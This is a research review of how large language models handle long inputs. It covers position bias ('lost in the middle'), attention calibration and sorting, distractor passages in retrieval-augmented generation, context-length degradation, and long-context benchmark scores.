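In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested whether training could produce the U-shaped curve. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from random weights on psychology tasks that used lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items.

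Models trained on free recall remembered almost everything, but they tended to start their recall with the first item. Models trained on running span recalled the most recent items best. When the team trained the GPT-2 models on both tasks together, recall followed a U-shaped curve, higher at the start and end of the list than in the middle. The same shape appeared when the team replaced the word lists with sequences of symbols that the model had to continue, a task closer to ordinary language model training.

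The combined training explains the recency, because it asked for the last items more often. The primacy is harder to explain, because free recall rewards every position equally. To find its source, the team trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads the list from left to right, also had strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other token, recalled all positions about equally well and began its answers anywhere in the list. These results support the causal-mask explanation, although the networks also differ in other ways.

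Salvatore and colleagues then disabled attention in the layers with strong sinks. Primacy disappeared in the free recall task, and the GPT-2 models got worse at recalling the whole list. Performance on the running span task did not change significantly. Disabling attention in whole layers could damage more than the sinks, but when the team disrupted attention to other positions instead, recall suffered only near those positions. In these small models, the sinks seem to help retrieve early items as well as absorb spare attention.

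Wu and colleagues also found that the training data affected which positions a network favoured. They trained small networks to find the label of an item among eight labelled items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the start. When it was always first or last, networks with position encodings did best at both ends and worst in the middle. No other placement they tried produced this U-shaped pattern. A network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned only the preference for the start, so the network's design limited what it could learn from the data.

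These experiments used short lists and tiny tasks, and they don't show which demands a commercial model's training data contains. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) studied a larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, during further training on long texts. The researchers hid a fact at different depths in the input and measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer. At first, in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model did worst when the fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through. That weakness shrank considerably as training continued. The mask and the residual connections were there throughout, so they can't by themselves determine how weak the middle is. However, the test used a single hidden fact, which is easy to find.

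### Correcting the attention

If position bias in attention causes the errors, removing it should improve the answers. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with models of the time in *Found in the Middle*. When they gave 20 documents to Vicuna-7B, an open model, its attention was highest for those at the start and end, even after they shuffled the documents. In 74% of the cases where the answer was in the middle and the model got the question wrong, the document closest in wording to its response was among the half of the documents that had received more attention.

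They assumed that the attention a document receives is roughly the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position. To estimate the bonus, they put a meaningless dummy document in the same place and measured the attention it received:

calibrated attention = attention to the document − attention to the dummy in the same place

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first document gets an attention value of 0.08 and a relevant document in the middle gets 0.05, so the first looks more important. If a dummy document would get 0.07 in first place and 0.02 in the middle, subtracting those values gives calibrated values of 0.01 for the first document and 0.03 for the relevant one, which now ranks higher.

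When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, ranking them by ordinary attention put the right one in the top three 21% of the time. Ranking them by calibrated attention raised this to 68%, so the model's attention contained information about relevance that the position bonus had hidden. When Hsieh and colleagues applied the same correction while the model was writing its answers, accuracy improved by up to 15 percentage points over existing methods. This is good evidence that biased attention caused some of these models' errors.

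Attention sorting reorders the documents instead of adjusting the model's attention. The model starts an answer, and the software measures how much attention each document received and moves those with the most to the end of the input. This process is repeated, often five times. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether correcting for position bias would make the repeats unnecessary. They tested two old models on 600 questions each, with inputs of about 28,000 tokens.

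| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83% | 35.83% |
| One sort | 94.83% | 47.17% |
| One sort with bias correction | 94.83% | 55.83% |
| Five sorts | 95.50% | 70.67% |

For the YaRN model, which strongly favours recent text, the correction closed 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times. It changed nothing for the other model, because a single sort had already moved the right document almost to the end of the list.

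Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does more than correct position bias. They may be right, but the remaining gap is weak evidence for a separate cause. Their correction is only an estimate, and a poor estimate would leave some of the bias in place. Each new sort also lets the model reread the documents with the relevant one closer to the end, where this model uses it best. The team chose the settings on the same questions it used for the results, which probably makes the correction look better than it is. According to the paper, an automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the text, with human review.

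### Why large models can have nearly flat curves

As models have grown, the measured gaps between positions have mostly shrunk or stayed about the same. A theory based only on the mask wrongly predicts stronger primacy in larger models, because it says primacy increases with the number of layers, and larger models usually have more layers (Qwen2.5 has 28 in its 7-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 72-billion one).

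The theories that include the residual connection describe influence, which is how much a small change at each position affects the output, averaged over many texts. They don't describe how accurately a model answers questions, which depends on whether attention can pick out the one relevant passage. A head that has learned to give most of its weight to the token that matches the question can do so wherever that token is. A model's average influence can therefore be U-shaped across positions even if the model answers equally well wherever the relevant passage is. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval to future work.

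A model's design probably gives it an initial bias, and training determines how much that bias affects its answers. This explanation best fits the nearly flat curves, and the Hunyuan result supports it most directly. But training demands alone don't explain everything. Salvatore and colleagues gave the Llama model the same combined task as the GPT-2 models, and it recalled the list almost perfectly at every position. It still began its answers from either end of the list, so the preference remained. They attribute the difference in accuracy from the GPT-2 models to the Llama model's greater complexity. However, the Llama model is only slightly larger than GPT-2 Large and uses a different position encoding, so size may not be the reason.

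When a model can't handle all positions well, it plausibly favours those its training rewards most, so a more capable model would give up less accuracy in the middle. Writing out intermediate steps may help in the same way. *Counting-Stars* (2024), an early long-context test that didn't clearly find a weak middle, suggested that models did better because they first recited the relevant sentences and then combined them. If this explanation is right, the weak middle should return when the task is hard enough for the model, which would fit the dip that newer models still had in the long United Nations reports.

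## Does position matter when the documents come from a real search system?

In most of the position experiments so far, exactly one document contained the answer, and researchers varied its position. The top five passages from a real search may include three with the answer or none, and some of the others may be misleading. When researchers have reordered five or ten real search results, average accuracy has changed very little. That evidence comes mainly from one study of four open models, and some later results conflict with it.

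### Measuring how misleading a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a measure of how strongly a passage misleads a model. They take a passage p that doesn't answer the question q and give the model only that passage. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

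DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model declines with probability 0.95, the distracting effect is 0.05. A passage that scores above 0.8 is a hard distractor, and one that scores below 0.2 is a weak distractor.

One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer was *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a passage stating that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B, a small open model, but only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. When Falcon received the right passage followed by this one, it wrongly answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

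Some models are easier to distract than others, but the passages that distract one model tend to distract the rest. Amiraz and colleagues also paired the gold passage with one distractor, in both orders, and tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, and a weak one by about 0.5 to 5 points.

The measure can count a passage as distracting even when it didn't mislead the model, because a model that can answer without the passage may do so despite the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the scores mainly to compare passages for the same question. A fixed threshold of 0.8 doesn't avoid this problem, because it applies to all questions alike.

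### Moving the right passage and the wrong one

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* to study the position of both misleading and relevant passages. They drew questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers obscure people and things. In a controlled test, they placed one relevant passage among four distractors and moved it through every position. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B.

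| Distractors | Relevant 1st | Relevant 2nd | Relevant 3rd | Relevant 4th | Relevant 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard, in 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| One hard, in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

When all the distractors were weak, accuracy varied by less than four points with the position of the relevant passage, and was slightly higher near the start and end than in the middle. For the same positions of the relevant passage, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points when it was third and 7.4 points when it was fifth and last. The last position was also where the relevant passage helped most.

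The same pattern appeared when Cuconasu and colleagues left out the relevant passage and varied the position of a hard distractor among weak ones. Qwen answered instead of declining in 36–44% of cases with the hard distractor at either end, and in 28–34% with it in between. The three Llama models they tested were less sensitive than Qwen to the position of the relevant passage, but hard distractors generally misled them more at the ends too.

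For example, one question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the accepted answer was 2002. The second passage listed the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City, while a hard distractor covered only the Summer Games. Qwen answered 1996 when the distractor was in fifth place, but 2002 when the team moved it to third.

### Five orders for the same search results

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues searched 27.5 million Wikipedia passages with BM25 or an embedding retriever, with and without a reranker. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge which passages were relevant and which answers were correct.

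Better retrieval returned more of the answers but also more hard distractors. With BM25, 51% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. The share was 60% with BM25 and a reranker, 63% with the embedding retriever, and 66% with the embedding retriever and the reranker. An irrelevant passage that a good retriever ranks highly must look a lot like an answer, so the model is also more likely to mistake it for one.

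Models answering from memory probably don't explain these shares. If they had inflated them, TriviaQA should have the highest share, because Qwen knew 69% of its answers without any documents. It had the lowest, at 45% with the best retrieval, compared with 76% for PopQA, where Qwen knew only 20%. But Cuconasu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that retrieved passages lower accuracy on more than 60% of the questions. A hard distractor was present in that many cases, but adding one in the controlled test lowered accuracy by only six or seven points, so the model still answered most questions correctly.

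They then compared five orders for the top passages:

- **Search order** puts the highest-ranked passage first, furthest from the question.
- **Reversed** puts it last, next to the question.
- **Random** shuffles the passages.
- **Relevance slots** puts the highest-ranked passages where a relevant passage had helped most in the controlled test. For Qwen, the best passage goes fifth and the next best goes first.
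- **Distraction slots** puts them where a hard distractor had done least harm, starting with third place for Qwen.

The results below are for the top five passages from the embedding retriever with the reranker.

| Model | Search order | Reversed | Random | Relevance slots | Distraction slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
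| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

The study made 56 comparisons with random order across the two numbers of passages, and only one showed a significant difference. With ten passages and the embedding retriever alone, Qwen scored 71.0% with relevance slots and 68.9% with random order. About three of the 56 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

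However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small effect. With 1,500 questions, if two orders give different results on one question in ten, a difference of up to about 1.6 points could be due to chance. The study also tested each order only against random order. Reversed order scored higher than search order in 12 of the 14 combinations of model, retriever and number of passages, by about one point on average. These comparisons share questions and models, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent comparisons would be, but reversing a list takes almost no compute.

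### Why reordering does so little

Cuconasu and colleagues argue that the effects of position cancel out. The retriever ranks both relevant passages and hard distractors near the top, so moving top-ranked passages into favoured positions gives both an advantage.

The controlled results for Qwen show how this could work. With the relevant passage in fifth place and the hard distractor in third, accuracy was 76.7%. When they swapped places, it was 71.6%. Suppose a system puts whichever of the two ranks higher in fifth place, and the retriever ranks the relevant one higher with probability p. Expected accuracy is then

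76.7p + 71.6(1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the system does no better than placing the two at random. If p is 0.7, it gains about one point. But only 53% of questions had a hard distractor in the top five, so the gain from this source over all questions would be about half a point, which is too small for this experiment to detect.

Cancellation may not be the only reason. When several retrieved passages contain the answer, one of them is likely to be in a good position whatever the order, and when none does, reordering can't help. The model may also know the answer already. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 72% on the three sets of questions without any documents and 74–75% with five passages, so a better order could add little. Qwen rose from 44% to around 70%, so this explanation fits it less well. The study didn't remove the hard distractors from real search results and reorder the remaining passages, which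 would have tested the cancellation explanation directly.

### Studies in which order matters more

Hutter, Rau and colleagues, in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (2025), moved one document containing the answer (the gold document) among four or nine distractors and found that position bias depended on the kind of distractor. Three models of 7 billion parameters or more showed significant position bias when the distractors were documents that BM25 had retrieved but that didn't contain the answer, and no significant bias when they were random documents. With five documents from Natural Questions, moving the gold document from first to last place lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45% among retrieved distractors, but by only 1.16% among random ones. The same move among retrieved distractors raised Mixtral's score by 6.81%.

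Llama 2 did better with the answer at the start, and Mixtral did better with it at the end. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 did best when the document was in the middle. A single rule for ordering passages would help some models and hurt others. These models are old, but the contrast suggests that the small English gaps in the 2026 test by Li and colleagues, which used random documents, might be larger with retrieved ones.

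Questions that depend on several facts may also be more sensitive to order. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested questions that require two to four linked facts. Answers were best with the relevant passages at the end and worst with them in the middle. These positions were again set by the experiment rather than by a search system. Cuconasu and colleagues used real search rankings but tested only single-fact questions.

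Two studies seem to contradict the finding that order hardly matters. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that putting the most relevant documents at the start or end improved accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in the five-order test. This benefit depends on knowing which documents are most relevant, which is harder when the ranking also favours hard distractors. *Rank4Gen* (2026) varied both the selection and the order of a retriever's top five documents, and performance changed substantially even when every document was relevant. But it is easier to find a good order by trying many than to find a rule that predicts one in advance, and only a rule would help with a new question.

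Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If reordering the documents corrects 100 answers out of 1,000 and spoils another 100, the average stays the same even though one answer in five has changed. *Stable-RAG* (2026) treats this instability as a problem in itself and describes a training method that makes answers less dependent on document order.

The closest thing to a replication is *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), which reran several kinds of order experiment with newer models. It found that small sets of questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of order, and that with real search results the effect depends strongly on the retriever and the model. It attributes discrepancies with an earlier industry study to limited topic coverage and the use of language models as judges. Cuconasu and colleagues also used a model as judge, so their result needs to be confirmed with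 other scoring methods, larger models and longer lists before engineers can treat order as unimportant.

### How many passages to insert

A system's designers also choose k, the number of passages put in the context. A larger k makes the answer more likely to be included but also adds distractors. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) varied k for four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the embedding retriever e5, accuracy first rose as k increased, then either levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy generally kept rising or fell only slightly.

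An invented example shows how both curves can arise. Suppose that going from 10 to 20 passages lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 76% when the passages include the answer, and that the model gets all other questions wrong. A strong retriever includes the answer for 85% of questions with 10 passages and 87% with 20, so overall accuracy falls from 68.0% to 66.1%. With a weaker retriever, that share might rise from 60% to 70%, which would raise overall accuracy from 48.0% to 53.2%.

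Jin and colleagues gave models one gold passage and a growing number of wrong passages. Wrong passages retrieved by e5 hurt performance more than those retrieved by BM25 or chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random passages but not with retrieved ones, so the added length alone can't explain its errors.

Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at both ends and the lowest-ranked in the middle, so that six passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. This made almost no difference with few passages, which agrees with the five-order test, but consistently improved accuracy with many. Reordering probably helps more with a long list because the list contains many low-ranked passages, which are rarely useful, to move out of the favoured positions.

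Longer passages are another option. In *LongRAG* (2024), retrieving 200 short passages raised the share of questions with the answer in the context to 91%, but the final answers got much worse. When the passages were much longer, answers improved or stayed level as the number of passages rose from one to eight. Training can also help. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on hard distractors, and it reached 49.4% accuracy on Natural Questions, compared with 46.9% after training on ordinary search results. The gain came from questions without a relevant passage. When there was one, accuracy was slightly lower, at 59.8% instead of 62.4%.

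Newer models seem to lose less from extra material. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents with visual evidence such as charts, compared answers from the right pages alone with answers from the top three retrieved pages. When those three included every page needed, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points. When a needed page was missing, they lost 35 to 39 points. For such models, leaving out evidence lowers scores far more than including a page or two that doesn't help. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even with all the right pages present. In 87% of the errors that it and Gemini 2.5 Pro made in this condition, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

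Three pages are too few to show where accuracy would start to fall for the newest models. The right number of passages to retrieve also depends on the question. Cuconasu and colleagues found little reason to go beyond ten passages when using a reranker for single-fact questions, because the later ones were mostly irrelevant. But in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which tested questions that needed two facts from a text of a million characters, the retriever had to return 920 lines, about a fifth of the text, to cover all the evidence. For questions like these, a better retriever or a second search is likely to help more than rearranging the first ten results.

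## Does a longer input hurt even when the model finds the fact?

Extra search results can lower accuracy because some of them resemble an answer, but text unrelated to the question might be harmless. Researchers often divide work on a long input into two steps, finding the relevant facts and then working out an answer from them. If that division is right, a model that finds the facts should do as well with 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text as with none.

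Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by measuring the two steps separately. "Retrieval" in the title means finding text inside the input, without a search engine.

### Copying the evidence and solving the problem

The researchers started with short problems that models usually handle well and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence first, in one piece, and the question last, then inserted essays by the investor Paul Graham between the two until the input reached the length they wanted. They chose this arrangement to make the evidence as easy to find as possible.

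The experiments used four kinds of problem. In VarSum, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the model has to find the sum of three of them. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and here the evidence also included worked steps. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the problem comes at the start and the four options at the end. In HumanEval, the description of a function comes at the start and the instruction to write the function at the end.

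The team tested whether the model could find the evidence by telling it to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. In a separate run, the team had the model solve the problem without copying anything first. The table compares inputs without filler to inputs with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler.

| Model and task | Copied exactly, no filler → 30,000 tokens | Solved, no filler → 30,000 tokens |
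|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, VarSum | 100% → 83.0% | 96.0% → 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 99.1% → 89.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 97.0% → 97.0% | 63.2% → 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 100% → 89.2% | 57.3% → 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B, VarSum | 100% → 99.0% | 68.0% → 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 95.3% → 84.6% | 70.6% → 36.4% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 97.4% → 68.5% | 54.1% → 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 81.5% → 91.0% | 34.8% → 0.0% |

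Llama's MMLU result is the clearest. The model copied 970 of 1,000 problems exactly at both lengths, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so Llama lost well over half of its advantage over chance. Most of this loss had occurred by 7,500 tokens, about 6% of Llama's 128,000-token window.

The word "perfect" in the paper's title is accurate for only some of these rows. On GSM8K, Llama's copying score fell by 10.1 points and its accuracy by 12.3, so failures to find the evidence could account for most of the drop in accuracy. Mistral's copying score on MMLU problems fell by more than its accuracy did. But exact copying is a strict test, because one changed word counts as a failure even if the model has understood the problem.

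### Blank filler and masked filler

The essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In another version, they masked the filler, which removed it from the attention calculation. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short problem, but the two were still 30,000 positions apart. Finally, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other at the end.

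The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, VarSum | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
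| Mistral 7B, VarSum | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Averaged over the eight rows, accuracy fell by about 41 points with essays between the evidence and the question, and by 24 with spaces there instead. With the spaces moved out of that gap, it fell by 14. The content of the filler therefore caused a good part of the drop, and the distance between evidence and question probably caused some more, but neither explains all of it.

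Blank text could do harm by taking attention away from the evidence, since a head's attention weights are scaled to add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence has a total raw weight of 1,000 before scaling, and the rest of a short prompt also has 1,000. The evidence then gets half of the attention. Adding 30,000 spaces with a raw weight of 0.1 each adds 3,000 to the total, which reduces the evidence's share to a fifth.

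Masked filler gets no attention, so it can't lower accuracy by drawing attention away from the evidence, but it still separates the evidence from the question. Spaces placed before the evidence can draw attention, but they don't add to that distance. Accuracy fell in both versions, so "length" seems to cover at least two causes. Du and colleagues didn't test masked filler placed before the evidence, which would remove both. Llama's position encoding depends on the distance between tokens, so it would be surprising if that arrangement did much harm, and a large drop would point to a third cause.

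Both kinds of filler are also unlike the models' training data, since ordinary text doesn't contain 30,000 spaces in a row or a gap of 30,000 positions. Some of the loss may come from that unfamiliarity. Masking hurt Llama more than spaces did on all four tasks, which would be odd if masking only removed a distraction. The team ran every experiment once, and the losses don't grow steadily with length. On VarSum with masked filler, Llama lost 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000.

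### Does copying show that the model found the fact?

A model that can copy a passage when told to may still fail to use it to answer a question. The copying prompt named the sections to reproduce and supplied the first heading. Once the copy has begun, the model only has to continue with the word that came next in the original. To solve a VarSum problem, the model must look up three variables by name among 50, and copying all 50 in order doesn't test that ability.

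One example in the paper shows the model failing after it found the fact. The problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and gave up. This is a single selected case. The MMLU prompt allowed only an option number as the answer, so there is no written reasoning to inspect.

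The experiment shows that a model can reproduce a fact and still fail to answer correctly from it. It is weaker evidence that a longer input harms reasoning itself, because the model may have looked up the wrong information while solving the problem.

### Larger models lost much less

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, with only spaces between the evidence and the question. They didn't measure copying because these models sometimes refused to recite the evidence, so the results can't show a loss "despite perfect retrieval". The table gives the change in percentage points at 30,000 spaces.

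| Model | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude | – | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

The paper's VarSum scores for Claude are identical to its HumanEval scores at every length. They match whole numbers of problems out of HumanEval's 164, so someone probably copied the row by mistake, and the table above leaves it out. (The paper also calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another.)

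Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, a drop that needs a different explanation from the other losses. A model that had only lost track of the problem should still have scored about 25% by guessing. Many of Claude's responses were probably refusals, or answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

Excluding that result, the commercial models lost about 2 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama and Mistral under the same conditions. Two of the VarSum scores stayed at 100%, so that task was too easy to reveal a small loss. Even so, the evidence for a large effect of length alone comes from two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

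### What reciting before answering fixes

If length causes the harm, the remedy is to shorten the input. Du and colleagues prompted the model to recite the relevant evidence from the long input, then sent a new request with only the recited text and the question. This takes two calls, and the model still has to process the whole input in the first.

On GSM8K with essay filler, Mistral's accuracy at 26,250 tokens was 66.7% with recitation and 35.5% without. Recitation also raised its accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so shortening the input can't explain the whole improvement.

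The team then tested GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a 2024 benchmark of 13 long-input tasks. The model has to answer from one or more of the multiple documents in the input. Recitation raised accuracy by up to 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder task at 32,000 tokens.

But recitation hardly changed the effect of length on that task. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.0 points without recitation and by 7.8 with it. On the easier task, accuracy fell more with recitation than without. Mistral's result was probably different because the evidence was easier to find. In the GSM8K test, it was always at the start under a clear heading, whereas in RULER the model had to pick the right documents from many. If the model recites the wrong documents, the short second prompt lacks the evidence needed to answer.

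Newer models that reason before answering copy much of their input without being told to. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-word sequences in seven models' reasoning that also appeared in the prompt. As the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude. The paper treats this copying as a fault and proposes training to reduce it. The two findings are compatible because reciting the few relevant sentences shortens the problem, while transcribing large parts of the input doesn't.

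### From needles to context rot

Early tests of long inputs mostly measured whether a model could find a fact. In the needle test, a model can often locate the planted sentence by matching words from the question. RULER added tasks such as tracking the values of variables through a text. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words that the question and the planted sentence shared. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores fell considerably as inputs grew, but the test also requires outside knowledge, so it doesn't measure only finding.

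This kind of decline is often called "context rot." Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) studied 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, The Decoder was describing "context rot" as researchers' term for the problem. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published the code for its experiments, so others can check them.

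Most of the experiments kept the question and its needle the same and changed the surrounding text, testing eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some worded much like the question and others much less so. At short lengths, the better models found even the less similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. The needle's position made no notable difference.

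Chroma then added distractors to a test with an easy needle. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor contained the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. Claude models tended to abstain when unsure, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer.

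Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text improved performance across all 18 models. Chroma expected the opposite, because a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, and has no explanation for the result. The shuffled and original texts were equally long, so length alone can't account for performance. The similarity between the needle and the surrounding text had no consistent effect, since needles that matched the topic were harder to find in Paul Graham's essays, but matching made little difference in scientific papers.

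A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version, and a gap remained even when they could reason before answering. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history didn't include the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting tomatoes, although both were there.

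In the last experiment, models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words that were all the same, such as "apple", except for one variant, such as "apples". Accuracy fell as the list grew, and some models began to produce unrelated text. The output grew along with the input, so the errors may come from writing a long answer as much as from reading a long prompt.

Chroma shows that a longer input can hurt performance even when the question stays the same. Unlike Du and colleagues, Chroma doesn't measure finding the fact separately from using it. The needle tests mostly measure finding, and a wrong answer in the tests with full conversation histories could come from a failure at either step.

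### Scores at a million tokens

Developers now often report results on a harder test of finding information, called multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a long conversation that contains several similar requests and must reproduce the reply to a specific one. In the version with eight needles, a user might ask for a poem about penguins eight times, and the model would have to reproduce the third poem. To do this, it has to track the order of the poems as well as match the word "penguins".

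The table gives scores on the second version of this test. The results for the two newer models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for the older ones come from CodingFleet, a company blog that reproduces an earlier OpenAI table.

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
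| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy over this range, while GPT-6 Astra scored about as well near a million tokens as GPT-5.4 did below 8,000. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, and for the two newer models it reports the best score across reasoning effort levels. The developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting difficulty with long inputs. That seems fair for finding text in a conversation, if others can reproduce the scores.

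Newer models don't always score higher on MRCR. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 32.2%, according to All Things How's summary of Anthropic's figures. Opus 4.7 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, with 87.6% compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, so a model can get better at repairing software while getting much worse at MRCR. R&D World reports a score of 26.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and warns that changes to the test make older scores hard to compare with newer ones.

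OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with them. Newer models have also come out since. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on a combined index and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

MRCR tests something close to the copying that Du and colleagues measured. The answer appears in the input word for word, and the model doesn't have to calculate with it, combine it with other facts or decide whether it is true. Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems and still got most of them wrong. GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model and may well not have that weakness, but MRCR can't show whether it does.

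GraphWalks requires the model to use many parts of the input rather than find a single fact. The input lists the links between points in a network, and the model has to start from one point and trace, step by step, which others it can reach. But Chroma points out that a longer input also means a larger network, so a falling score could be due to the harder problem as easily as to the longer text.

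### Longer inputs and shorter reasoning

Studies from 2026 that keep the problem fixed suggest that a longer input may also do harm by making models reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave thinking models olympiad-level maths problems either alone, after a long inserted text, or as part of a larger task. Compared with the problem alone, performance in the other conditions fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also wrote up to 74% less reasoning on average.

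Shorter reasoning may explain the lower scores, since skipping steps is more likely to cause errors on hard problems. It would also help explain why the effect varies so much between tasks, since a model that cuts its reasoning on an easy question may score just as well. But the study shows only that shorter reasoning and lower scores occur together, which doesn't prove that one causes the other.

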